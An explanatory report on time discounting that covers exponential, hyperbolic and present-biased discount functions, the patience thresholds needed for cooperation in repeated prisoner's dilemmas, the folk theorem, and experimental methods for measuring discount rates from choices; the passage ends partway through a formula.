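# Time discounting as a measure of foresight and cooperation in agents

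## What discounting is and what it is supposed to reveal

Time discounting means giving a later payoff less weight than an equal payoff now. Economists use the idea to explain saving and borrowing, psychologists use it to study self-control, and computer scientists build it into programs that learn from reward. In game theory, when two parties deal with each other repeatedly, the weight each puts on future dealings helps determine whether they can cooperate. Partly for that reason, people often read a low discount rate as a sign of foresight, and the rate can seem like a useful measure of an agent, whether a person, an animal or a program.

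### From one choice to a discount factor

Suppose someone finds $100 now and $120 in a year equally good. A dollar in a year is then worth 100/120 of a dollar now to her. That fraction, about 0.83, is her discount factor, written δ, which is the weight she gives a payoff one period later relative to the same payoff now. Her discount rate, the speed at which this weight falls with delay, is 1/δ − 1, or 20 per cent a year. A patient person has a high discount factor and a low discount rate.

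If a person chooses $100 now over $120 in a year, the choice shows only that her annual discount factor is below about 0.83. Measuring the factor more precisely requires finding the later amount that she values the same as $100 now, or narrowing the range with a series of choices. The calculation also assumes that every dollar is worth the same to her, which is roughly true for small sums at best.

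The measured δ also doesn't show why she wants the money now. She may doubt that the later payment will arrive, or expect to be richer next year and need it less. For this reason, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) distinguish two terms in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of the economic and psychological literature. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and "time preference" for the narrower preference for having utility (roughly, well-being) sooner. A measured δ is first of all a measure of time discounting in this broad sense.

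### Three discount functions

A single discount factor determines how heavily an agent weighs a payoff one period away. Longer delays require a discount function, which gives the weight of a payoff t periods away.

An agent that discounts exponentially reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each period of delay, so a reward t periods away has weight δ^t. The single number δ fully describes how the agent discounts.

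Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward delayed by t periods a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The discount rate between period t and the next is k/(1 + kt). This rate starts at k and shrinks as the delay grows, so postponing a reward by a day reduces its value much more if it is due today than if it is due in a year.

The third function adds a present bias, β, to exponential discounting. An immediate payoff has weight 1 and a payoff t periods away has weight βδ^t, with β below 1, so every delayed payoff gets the same extra reduction. The discount rate is 1/(βδ) − 1 for the first period and 1/δ − 1 for each later period. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised this form in 1968 to study how generations treat their descendants. David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to a person's conflict with her later self,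 because it has a steep initial drop like the hyperbola's and keeps most of the exponential's mathematical simplicity.

The three can agree exactly about the next period and still part company later:

| Delay in periods | Exponential (δ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 1/9) | Present-biased (β = 0.92, δ = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
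| 50 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

A question about one period of delay cannot distinguish these agents, but at a delay of fifty periods the present-biased agent gives a payoff about 65 times the weight that the exponential agent does. Anyone who wants to infer long-range concern from short-range choices therefore has to assume a shape for the discount function, and the conclusion depends heavily on the shape they assume.

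### Preference reversals

The shape of the discount curve also affects whether an agent sticks to its own plans. Frederick and colleagues give the standard example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Both choices offer an extra $10 for waiting one more day.

Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth 110/1.2, or about $92, to her today, so she takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the $100 is worth 100/7, or $14.29, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or $15.28, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the $100 is five days away, both options are worth $50, and after that she prefers the $100. A present-biased agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 per day (values Laibson uses to draw his curve) switches to the $100 only when it becomes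 available immediately. An exponential discounter never switches, because she compares 100 with 110δ whatever the dates.

Laibson attributes the switch to a change in the relative weight a consumer gives two fixed dates. Today, the later of two consecutive future periods has δ times the weight of the earlier one. Once the earlier period becomes the present, the later one has only βδ times its weight. He models the consumer as a series of selves, each in control for one period and playing a game against the selves that follow. Such an agent can sincerely plan to start cooperating next round, then put it off again when that round arrives.

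Frederick and colleagues report that experimenters have found reversals in people and in pigeons, though the subjects faced the near pair and the distant pair at about the same time. These studies therefore don't show that someone who today chooses the $110 would change her mind after thirty days of waiting. That follows only if her discount function stays the same in the meantime. The pattern does not depend on money. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a lecture to economists, offers a thought experiment about choosing between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then between the same pair delayed by a week.

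### The length of a period

A discount factor is meaningful only if its period is specified. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 per year has a monthly factor of 0.9^(1/12), about 0.991, because the twelve monthly factors must multiply to 0.9. Someone with a factor of 0.9 per *day* gives a payoff a year away only about 2 × 10^-17 of the weight she gives an immediate one.

For a hyperbolic discounter, converting k from a yearly to a monthly rate means dividing it by twelve, because k multiplies the delay. The present-bias parameter β can't be converted this way, because it applies to whatever is not "now", and so its meaning depends on whether "now" lasts a minute or a month.

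This matters for cooperation because the discount factor in a repeated game applies to the time between rounds. Two firms that each have a discount factor of 0.9 a year have a factor of 0.991 per round if they reset prices monthly, and 0.9 if they reset them yearly. They are equally patient in both cases, but a firm that undercuts the other faces a response after a month in the first case and after a year in the second.

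### A game that may end

In 1834, the Scottish economist John Rae observed that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals", and attributed their spending to the danger of their lives. Similar reasoning applies to repeated games. Suppose that after every round, another follows with continuation probability p. Round t then takes place with probability p^t, so a player who maximises expected payoff gives it that weight. She behaves like an exponential discounter with δ = p, even if she has no preference for having things early.

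When a player discounts for time and the game might also end, the two factors multiply. If the player's time factor is 0.98 per round and the game continues with probability 0.75, a payoff in the next round has weight 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735. A player with no time preference in a game that continues with probability 0.735 would make the same choices, so an observer cannot distinguish the two factors from the choices alone. This equivalence lets experimenters change the weight of future payoffs in an afternoon by adjusting the continuation probability, p.

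People's choices do not always follow expected payoffs. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, who asked one group to choose between 100 Dutch florins at once and 110 florins in a month. In that group, 82 per cent took the smaller, immediate sum. A second group chose between a 50 per cent chance of each sum, and only 39 per cent chose the immediate one. Halving both chances should not affect the choice if people multiply each sum's discounted value by its probability, so they must have been choosing in some other way.

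### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The usual test bed for cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each entry below gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), so in a single round two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated. R is also more than half of T + S, so two players do better by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other.

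In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperating partner gets 2 more points in that round than she would by cooperating. If the partner defects from then on, she gets at most 1 point in each later round, instead of the 3 she would get from continued cooperation. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on how much weight the later rounds carry. The critical discount factor is the lowest δ at which a given cooperative strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. This reasoning requires that the players not both know which round is the last. If they do, self-interested players defect in that round, which leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

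### A discount factor that someone chooses

Researchers have to infer a person's discount factor, but in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, the designer sets it. The program's training objective is the sum of its successive rewards, weighted by 1, γ, γ² and so on, where γ is the discount factor. Values of γ around 0.99 are common.

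Those weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers use as a rule of thumb for the effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that count for much. The horizon is 100 steps with γ = 0.99 and 10 steps with γ = 0.9. The same formula gives the expected length of a game with continuation probability p, which is four rounds when p = 0.75. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and 37 per cent of the total weight lies at that distance or beyond. The horizon is measured in steps, so 100 steps mean ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and more than three months for a program that acts once a day.

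Designers often choose γ for practical reasons, since a lower value can make learning faster and more stable. The value of γ also doesn't measure skill. Before training, a program with γ = 0.999 has an objective that extends about a thousand steps ahead, but it cannot yet predict what any of its actions will lead to.

### Two claims, and what they run together

One claim about discounting is that agents who discount less cooperate more. Another is that low discounting shows foresight, the ability to predict the later consequences of present actions.

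Repeated-game theory gives the first claim limited support. A high enough discount factor δ makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but does not guarantee it, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium at any δ, and even a very patient pair may be stuck in it. Finding out whether patient agents actually cooperate more requires observation.

The second claim is older than the formulas. In 1889 the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued that people systematically underestimate their future wants because they imagine them incompletely, because their will fails them even when they know better, and because life is short and uncertain. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", meaning that future pleasures look smaller to us than they are. In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson published the discounted-utility model,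 which combined all such motives into one constant rate. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure utility and brought in choices over time as a means of doing so. He assumed a constant rate "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a discounted sum of utility. Economists adopted the model anyway. Frederick and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, since no body of evidence had shown it to be right.

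Böhm-Bawerk's list already separates causes that a single discount rate combines. An agent may fail to provide for the future because it does not care about it, because it does not predict it, or because it cannot carry out a long-term plan. A smoker who knows the risks exactly may still smoke because he discounts them heavily. Someone who values her old age as much as her youth may save too little because she expects to die at seventy, when she will in fact live to ninety-five. Her savings will look like those of an impatient person, which can be called as-if discounting.

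People can foresee a future outcome and care about it, yet still fail to carry out a good plan. In a study that Frederick and colleagues describe, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let one group of executive students at MIT set their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for each day late. The students could have made all three due at the end of the term, but many chose earlier dates, which suggests that they foresaw their own delays and cared enough to guard against them. Few spaced their deadlines evenly, though, and the rest did worse in the course than students whose deadlines were evenly spaced.

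A choice between $100 now and $120 in a year is mainly evidence of how much a person cares about the future. It reveals little about whether she can foresee consequences or carry out a plan. The question states both outcomes, so she has to forecast only whether the money will come and what it will be worth to her, and the only plan she might have to carry out is to wait. A test of her foresight would need a problem in which she must work out the consequences herself.

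## How patient an agent must be for cooperation to pay

The critical discount factor is the lowest δ at which a player does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting. It depends on the payoffs, how players respond to a defection and what each expects of the other. The calculations here use the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). The players care only about their own points, see each other's moves and know of no last round.

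### Grim trigger

A player who follows grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever. Suppose a second player faces her and is deciding what to do. If he cooperates in every round, he gets R each time, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If he defects, he gets T once. She then defects in every later round, so his best reply is to defect as well, and he gets P from then on:

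T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δT + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the critical discount factor is 2/4 = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

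He gains nothing by delaying the defection, because he faces the same choice in every round until someone defects. The threat is also credible, because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect. This makes the equilibrium subgame perfect, which means that no player would want to abandon the strategy at any point, even after someone has deviated from it.

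In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out that no punishment is harsher than grim trigger's. No other strategy can therefore sustain cooperation in every round at a lower δ. The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) held T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12 and varied R. The threshold is 0.72 when R is 32, 0.40 when R is 40 and 0.08 when R is 48.

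The condition can also be written in a form that is useful for agents who do not discount exponentially. A defector gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round, so cooperation pays if the total weight on all later rounds is at least (T − R)/(R − P). For an exponential discounter, that total is δ/(1 − δ), which must be at least 1 in this game.

### Tit-for-tat and taking turns

A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A defector can make amends to her. If he defects once and then returns to cooperating, he gets 5 instead of 3 in the first of these rounds and 0 instead of 3 in the next, after which both cooperate again. He gains T − R = 2 now and loses R − S = 3 one round later, so the defection does not pay if

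δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Alternating between defection and cooperation leads to the same condition, δ ≥ 2/3. Defecting for ever gives a player the same payoff as it would against grim trigger, so δ ≥ 0.5 is enough to deter it. Tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium when δ is at least the larger of the two thresholds, which is 2/3 with these payoffs. This is higher than grim trigger's threshold because a defector who returns to cooperating is punished for only one round.

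Another weakness of tit-for-tat is that if both players follow it and one defects, they retaliate in turn forever, each alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0. When δ is above 2/3, the injured player would do better to ignore the defection and get 3 every round. Tit-for-tat is then an equilibrium but not a subgame perfect one, because the injured player would not want to carry out the punishment.

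Players who are too impatient for steady cooperation can still do better than mutual defection. Suppose they take turns, one defecting while the other cooperates, and both defect forever if either breaks the pattern. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, and keeps alternating, which is worth 5δ/(1 − δ²). Breaking the pattern is worth 1/(1 − δ). She keeps to the pattern if δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P), which is 0.25. Two players with δ = 0.3 therefore can't sustain cooperation in every round, but they can take turns and average roughly 2.5 points each per round, which a count of mutually cooperative rounds would miss.

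### Doubt about the other player

The grim-trigger threshold assumes that each player is certain the other will start by cooperating. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) analyzes the case where players are uncertain. In this case, a player believes that the other follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise defects in every round, and she chooses between the same two strategies.

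If the other player always defects, grim trigger costs her P − S = 1 point, because she cooperates in the opening round and gets 0 instead of 1. If the other player follows grim trigger, her gain from following it too is

R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ) = (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.5 that gain is exactly zero. She is indifferent when she is certain of the other player, and the slightest doubt tips her towards defecting. At δ = 0.6 the gain is 1 point, just enough to balance an even chance of losing 1. The threshold for p = ½ is therefore 0.6, and the general formula is

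δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

Above this figure cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other equally likely to follow either strategy. The threshold rises further as she becomes less confident that the other will cooperate, reaching about 0.85 when p is 0.1. For players who have talked beforehand, Andres suggests a belief of about 0.9, which gives a threshold of 0.51 here.

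The same calculation can start from a player's patience and find how confident she must be that her partner plays grim trigger. At δ = 0.75, the gain from cooperating with a grim-trigger player is 4 points, so a 20 per cent chance of meeting one is enough. At δ = 0.9, the gain is 16 points and a chance of about 6 per cent is enough. Patience therefore still matters above the equilibrium threshold, because a more patient player needs less confidence in her partner to cooperate.

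The payoff for cooperating with a defector, S, does not appear in the grim-trigger condition, but it strongly affects the risk-dominance threshold. If S falls from 0 to −5, the grim-trigger threshold stays at 0.5 while the risk-dominance threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The tit-for-tat threshold falls from 2/3 to 0.5, because a player who defects and then returns to cooperation now receives a lower payoff while being punished. In the 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, the risk-dominance thresholds are 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39, and the last is nearly five times the discount factor that equilibrium requires in that game. Laboratory cooperation tends to follow risk dominance more closely than the equilibrium condition, though many pairs above both thresholds still defect.

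These figures compare only two of the infinitely many possible strategies. A player who thinks the other may be following tit-for-tat, or may defect by accident, would need a different calculation.

### Present bias

A present-biased player's weights on all later rounds add up to βδ/(1 − δ). She cooperates with a grim-trigger player if

βδ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

The right-hand side is 1 in this game. With β = 0.7, the condition becomes 0.7δ ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 1/1.7, so present bias raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.59.

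*Repeated games with present-biased preferences* (Chade, Prokopovych and Smith, 2008) combines β and δ into an "effective discount factor", βδ/(1 − δ + βδ). An exponential discounter with this factor would put the same total value on an endless stream of equal payoffs as the present-biased player does. For example, a player with β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7 has an effective factor of 2/3. Facing grim trigger, she makes the same choice as an exponential discounter with a factor of 2/3, because the punishment is the same loss in every later round.

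The equivalence fails for short punishments. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects once and then cooperates again bears the whole loss in the next round, which the player weights by βδ. Defecting is unattractive only if βδ ≥ 2/3, which requires δ to be at least 0.95 when β = 0.7. Present bias therefore makes cooperation much harder to sustain under a forgiving strategy than under a grim one.

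Present bias can also lead a player to defect after planning to cooperate. Suppose her present-bias factor β is 0.7, her discount factor δ is 0.55, and a game against a grim-trigger player starts next week. Today, she discounts every round of the game by the same β, which cancels out, so she compares the rounds using δ alone. Since 0.55 is above the threshold of 0.5, she intends to cooperate. When the game begins, β applies to every round except the first, which raises the threshold to 0.59, so she defects. A researcher who asked her only about future rewards would measure δ but miss β, which causes her to defect.

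For players who clear the threshold, the conflict between present and future selves does not prevent cooperation. Chade and colleagues prove that players can support any equilibrium course of play with strategies on which all their successive selves agree. Under these strategies, a defector faces the worst equilibrium available to her. The gain from defecting looks largest when it is immediate, so a player who resists it today has no wish to plan a defection for later.

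In the prisoner's dilemma, a rise in β or δ never removes an average payoff that the players could sustain before, but this is not true of every game. Chade and colleagues construct a game in which δ is 0.7 and raising β from 11/21 to 12/21 lifts one player's worst equilibrium payoff from 0.100 to about 0.104. To reach the old minimum, she has to accept a loss now in return for a reward later. If she refuses, she avoids the loss and can still expect some future payoff, which she values more when she is less biased toward the present. She is therefore harder to hold to a very low payoff.

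### How far apart the rounds have to be

All of these thresholds apply per round, and an agent with a yearly factor of 0.9 has a factor of 0.9ⁿ between rounds that are n years apart. That number falls below 0.5 only when n exceeds 6.6. The other ways of cooperating give similarly long gaps:

| Way of cooperating | Lowest δ per round | Longest gap between rounds at a yearly factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
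| Taking turns, then mutual defection if either breaks the pattern | 0.25 | 13.2 years |
| Grim trigger | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
| Grim trigger with present bias (β = 0.7) | 0.59 | 5.0 years |
| Grim trigger with an even chance that the other always defects | 0.60 | 4.8 years |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | 3.8 years |

For partners who meet every week, the grim-trigger condition fails only if an exponential discounter's yearly factor is below 0.5⁵², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Hardly anyone is that impatient. If such partners defect on each other, it is more likely because they distrust each other, expect the relationship to end or have payoffs different from those in the table. Whether they cooperate is therefore very weak evidence about their discount rates.

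Ordinary differences in patience start to matter when any round may well be the last. Suppose that rounds are a year apart and the game continues after each one with probability 0.55. A player with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 has a combined factor of 0.495, which is below the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation, and defects against a grim-trigger partner. A player with a yearly factor of 0.95 has a combined factor of 0.52 and cooperates. If the continuation probability drops below 0.5, even a player with no time preference defects.

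A large temptation has the same effect. Suppose two business partners share an account that either could empty, with T = 103, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −100. The grim-trigger threshold is 100/102, or 0.98. If they deal with each other monthly, a yearly discount factor of 0.9 (0.991 a month) is high enough to sustain cooperation, but 0.7 (0.971 a month) is not. Researchers who want to study how patience affects cooperation should look for cases like these, where rounds are rare, the future is uncertain or there is a lot to steal.

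Whether an agent cooperates also depends on the shape of her discount function. The three agents tabulated earlier in this report all give the next period a weight of 0.90, but grim trigger relies on the total weight they put on all later periods. That total is 9 for the exponential discounter, 45 for the present-biased one, and infinite for the hyperbolic one, because her weights shrink so slowly. If an agent gained twenty times as much from defecting as she would then lose in each later round, the exponential discounter would defect and the other two would cooperate.

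### The folk theorem

A player whose discount factor δ is above the threshold has a reason to cooperate with someone who follows grim trigger, but its patience gives it no grounds to expect that anyone will follow that strategy. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ.

The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If players are patient enough, every combination of average payoffs that meets two conditions is an equilibrium outcome of the endlessly repeated game. The players must be able to reach the payoffs by some mixture of moves, and each player must get more than she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee herself 1 point a round by always defecting.

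Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) established the version closest to grim trigger. Players keep to an agreed pattern, and after any deviation they switch permanently to an equilibrium of the single round. With enough patience, this supports any pattern that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) extended the result to games in which players can hold each other's payoffs below those of the single-round equilibrium. In their two-player proof, players respond to a deviation by holding each other's payoffs down as far as possible for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the agreed pattern. If a player fails to carry out the punishment, it starts again. Games with more players need a further condition so that those who carry out a punishment can be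 rewarded. The theorem fails in the paper's three-player example because everyone always receives the same payoff, so no such reward is possible.

Some equilibria are very unequal. Suppose two players alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which the first cooperates while the second defects, and both defect forever if either deviates. The first player averages about 1.5 points per round and the second about 4. The first player is most tempted to defect in the rounds of mutual cooperation, and she resists only if δ is at least 0.84. At δ = 0.9, a fair arrangement, this exploitative one and mutual defection are all equilibria, so she may end up in any of them. At δ = 0.7, the exploitative arrangement would collapse because she would do better by defecting. Her patience therefore makes her easier to exploit. *Evolution of Impatience* describes other games in which threats of future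 retaliation can coerce a patient player into outcomes worse than those of a single round.

The theorem allows many equilibria, which limits how much we can predict from a discount factor. Self-interested players will not cooperate if δ is below every relevant threshold, but they may or may not cooperate if it is above them. Economists have often assumed that players then settle on an equilibrium that is best for them jointly, but Dal Bó and Fréchette find that this assumption does not match laboratory behaviour.

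When self-interested players know which round is the last, and each is certain that the other is self-interested too, they defect throughout, however patient they are. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can change if each player thinks there is a slight chance that the other is committed to cooperating until someone defects. In a long enough game, an ordinary player then does better to cooperate in all but the closing rounds, since defecting early would forfeit any chance of a long run of cooperation. Players who don't discount at all may therefore cooperate or defect in a finite game, depending on what they believe about each other.

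### Partners who discount differently

Two partners rarely discount at the same rate. Firms borrow at different interest rates, and one spouse may expect to live longer than the other. Under grim trigger, each player's discount factor has to meet the threshold, so whether cooperation can last depends on the less patient one. Two players with factors of 0.6 can sustain cooperation, but a pair with factors of 0.9 and 0.3 can't, even though the average is the same.

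Partners who differ in patience can make a trade that equally patient ones cannot. The impatient partner takes more now and the patient one more later, and each values what she gets above what she gives up. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that such trades make average payoffs feasible that no mixture of single-round payoffs could provide. Fujishige and Chen (2013) later proved that a longer horizon widens the range of feasible payoffs further. But Lehrer and Pauzner also found that many of these trades are not equilibria, however patient the players are, even when both would profit over the whole game. The player who collects early will break the bargain afterwards if what remains for her is worth less than what she could get by breaking it.

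Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people make such trades. Their 204 participants at Princeton played a repeated coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, one outcome gave 6 points to the first player and 1 to the second, another gave the reverse, and both players got nothing if they failed to coordinate. The experimenters set the discount factors through continuation probabilities, drawing separately for each player whether her points would keep counting. Participants chose in blocks of 12 rounds and learned only at the end of a block whether their own participation had ended earlier. Each person played ten games with changing partners, and each pair could chat before their game.

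The results for the last five games were as follows:

| Discount factors of the pair | Participants | Games with strict turn-taking | Games with a trade over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 42 | 53% | 19% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 46 | 91% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 56 | 39% | 22% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 60 | 1% | 93% |

In a trade, one player took the 6 points for the first few rounds and the other took them in every round after that. At 0.9 for the patient player and 0.3 for the impatient one, both do better by trading than by taking turns. If they take turns and the impatient player goes first, she can expect about 6.9 points and the patient player 33.7. If they trade and she takes the 6 points for the first two rounds, she can expect 7.9 and her partner 50.5. Two rounds is also the efficient length by the experimenters' criterion, which scales each player's points by how long she can expect to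 play. Most trades were slightly more generous to the impatient player, with 70 per cent giving her three rounds and 29 per cent giving her two.

Even a small difference in discount factors helped players coordinate. When both had a factor of 0.3, each badly wanted the high payoff in the first round, and 10 per cent of their conversations ended without agreement. When one had a factor of 0.4 and the other 0.3, fewer than 1 per cent did, and first-round coordination failures were significantly rarer. The difference gave them a way to decide who would get the high payoff first, usually the less patient player.

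Unequal patience does not help cooperation in every game. In this game, both ways of coordinating are equilibria of a single round, so a player who has had her early 6 points cannot gain by refusing the 1 point that follows. Agranov and colleagues saw no one break an agreed trade in the pairs with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same bargain would have the impatient player defect on a cooperating partner for two rounds, then cooperate forever while the partner defected. She would break the bargain after those two rounds, because she would get 1 point a round by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same pair could still take turns defecting, since that requires a discount factor of only 0.25, but the patient player could never be repaid with more than one good round at a time.

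## Measuring a discount rate from choices between sooner and later rewards

Agranov and colleagues knew how patient their players were because they had set the discount factors. To compare an ordinary person's discount factor with the thresholds for cooperation, researchers first have to estimate it from the person's choices, usually between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 222 empirical papers, more than 60 per cent of which used choices of this kind.

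### From an indifference point to a discount function

A researcher fixes a later reward and its delay, say $100 in 30 days, and varies an immediate reward until the participant finds the two equally good. Suppose the participant turns down an immediate $50 and $75 to wait for the $100, takes $87.50 and $81.25, and turns down $78.13. Her indifference point lies between $78.13 and $81.25, or roughly $80.

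The next step is to fit a discount function. If she discounts hyperbolically, 80 = 100/(1 + 30k), so k is 0.25/30, or about 0.0083 a day. If she discounts exponentially, 80 = 100δ³⁰, so δ is about 0.9926 a day. Both curves fit the one point exactly, but $100 in 180 days is worth $40 today on the hyperbola and about $26 on the exponential.

A second indifference point of $40 at 180 days would rule out the exponential but would not prove the hyperbola, because a present-biased function with β = 0.92 and δ = 0.9954 also passes through both points. The researcher needs at least a third delay to distinguish them. At one year, for example, the hyperbola gives about $25 and the present-biased function about $17.

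As with the three agents tabulated earlier, the choice of curve can reverse a prediction about cooperation. If this participant meets a grim-trigger player every 180 days, she cooperates only when her weights on all later rounds add up to at least 1. The exponential fit predicts that she will defect, because those weights add up to 0.36. Under the hyperbolic fit, the next five rounds alone add up to 1.09, so she cooperates.

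People's choices are noisy, so researchers look for the parameters that make the whole set of choices most likely, allowing for more mistakes when two options are close in value. They usually analyse the logarithm of k, because a few people have very high values. In *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine*, healthy participants had a mean k of 0.045 and people with opioid dependence had a mean of 0.084. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth $43 and $28 today. The standard deviation in each group was about as large as the mean, so the two groups' values overlapped a lot.

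Some researchers plot the value of a reward against its delay and measure the area under the line, so they don't have to choose a discount function. They can use the area to rank people by patience, but not to calculate how much weight a person gives the next round of a game, so they can't compare it with a critical discount factor.

The last step is to check the answers for consistency. The value a participant gives a reward should fall as the delay grows, and on an ordered list she should switch between options only once. A common rule by the psychologists Matthew Johnson and Warren Bickel flags anyone whose indifference point jumps upwards at a longer delay, and anyone who hardly discounts at all. Excluding the eight participants this rule flagged in the drug trial *No Evidence of Moderated Impulsivity Following Administration of the IMPase Inhibitor Ebselen* made little difference. The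 second part of the rule should be applied carefully in a study of patience, because it flags very patient participants even when they answer truthfully.

### Ways of asking

In a choice list, the participant sees all the choices on one page, with one of the amounts rising from row to row. Lists are easy to score, and the experimenter can make the choices real by drawing one row at random and paying whatever the participant chose there. A list's precision depends on the gaps between its rows. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure discount rates?*, give the example of someone who prefers $300 now to $475 in ten years, but prefers $900 in ten years to $300 now. They take the midpoint, $687.50, as the indifference point. That implies a k of 0.13 a year, although any value from 0.06 to 0.20 fits both answers.

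Adaptive titration narrows the range faster by basing each offer on the previous answer, as in the $80 example. Newer versions calculate which question would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* compared a Bayesian method of this type with an ordinary staircase in 58 students, who made 42 choices in each session. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two sessions on the same visit was 0.96 and 0.98 with the Bayesian method and 0.90 and 0.95 with the staircase.

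Adaptive methods have two drawbacks. First, a participant who works out how the offers respond to her answers can feign impatience early to get larger delayed offers later. Second, *Measuring time preference* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Bayesian methods start from an assumed discount function, so their estimates are only as good as that assumption.

In matching, participants state the amount that would make them indifferent, so every answer is an indifference point. Hardisty and colleagues compared matching with the choice methods by asking people online about a $300 rebate now or a larger one in 1, 10 or 50 years. Among the 316 who passed an attention check, the median k for gains was 0.74 a year with matching, 1.59 with fixed lists and 2.55 with a staircase. Participants were randomly assigned to a method, so the method itself made the staircase group look more than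 three times as impatient as the matching group. Participants found choices easier to understand than matching, and rates from choices better predicted consequential behaviour such as smoking. However, the amounts on offer and their order influenced the choices, so an estimate from a list depends partly on how the list was designed.

The 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire, developed by the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues, gives a quick but less precise estimate of k. Each item has a break-even k, the value at which someone would be indifferent between the two rewards. It is 0.00016 for a choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, and 0.25 for a choice between $11 today and $30 in a week. The items cover nine levels of k at each of three reward sizes. The participant in the $80 example would wait on items with a break-even k of 0.016 or more and take the sooner reward on items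 at 0.006 or less, so her k lies between those values. The questionnaire takes a few minutes, and researchers have used it in many populations, so they can compare results easily. But because every sooner reward is available today and the scoring assumes a hyperbola, they can't use it to isolate β or test which discount function fits.

The economists James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger introduced the convex time budget in 2012 to measure discounting and the curvature of utility together. The participant divides a sum between two dates at a stated exchange rate. Suppose each dollar she gives up today adds $1.25 in 30 days. If her utility is a straight line, she puts everything on one date, but if each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last, she may prefer to receive something on both. Writing her utility as x^α, with α below 1, and the exchange rate as P, her best split satisfies

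(x_now/x_later)^(α − 1) = Pβδᵗ.

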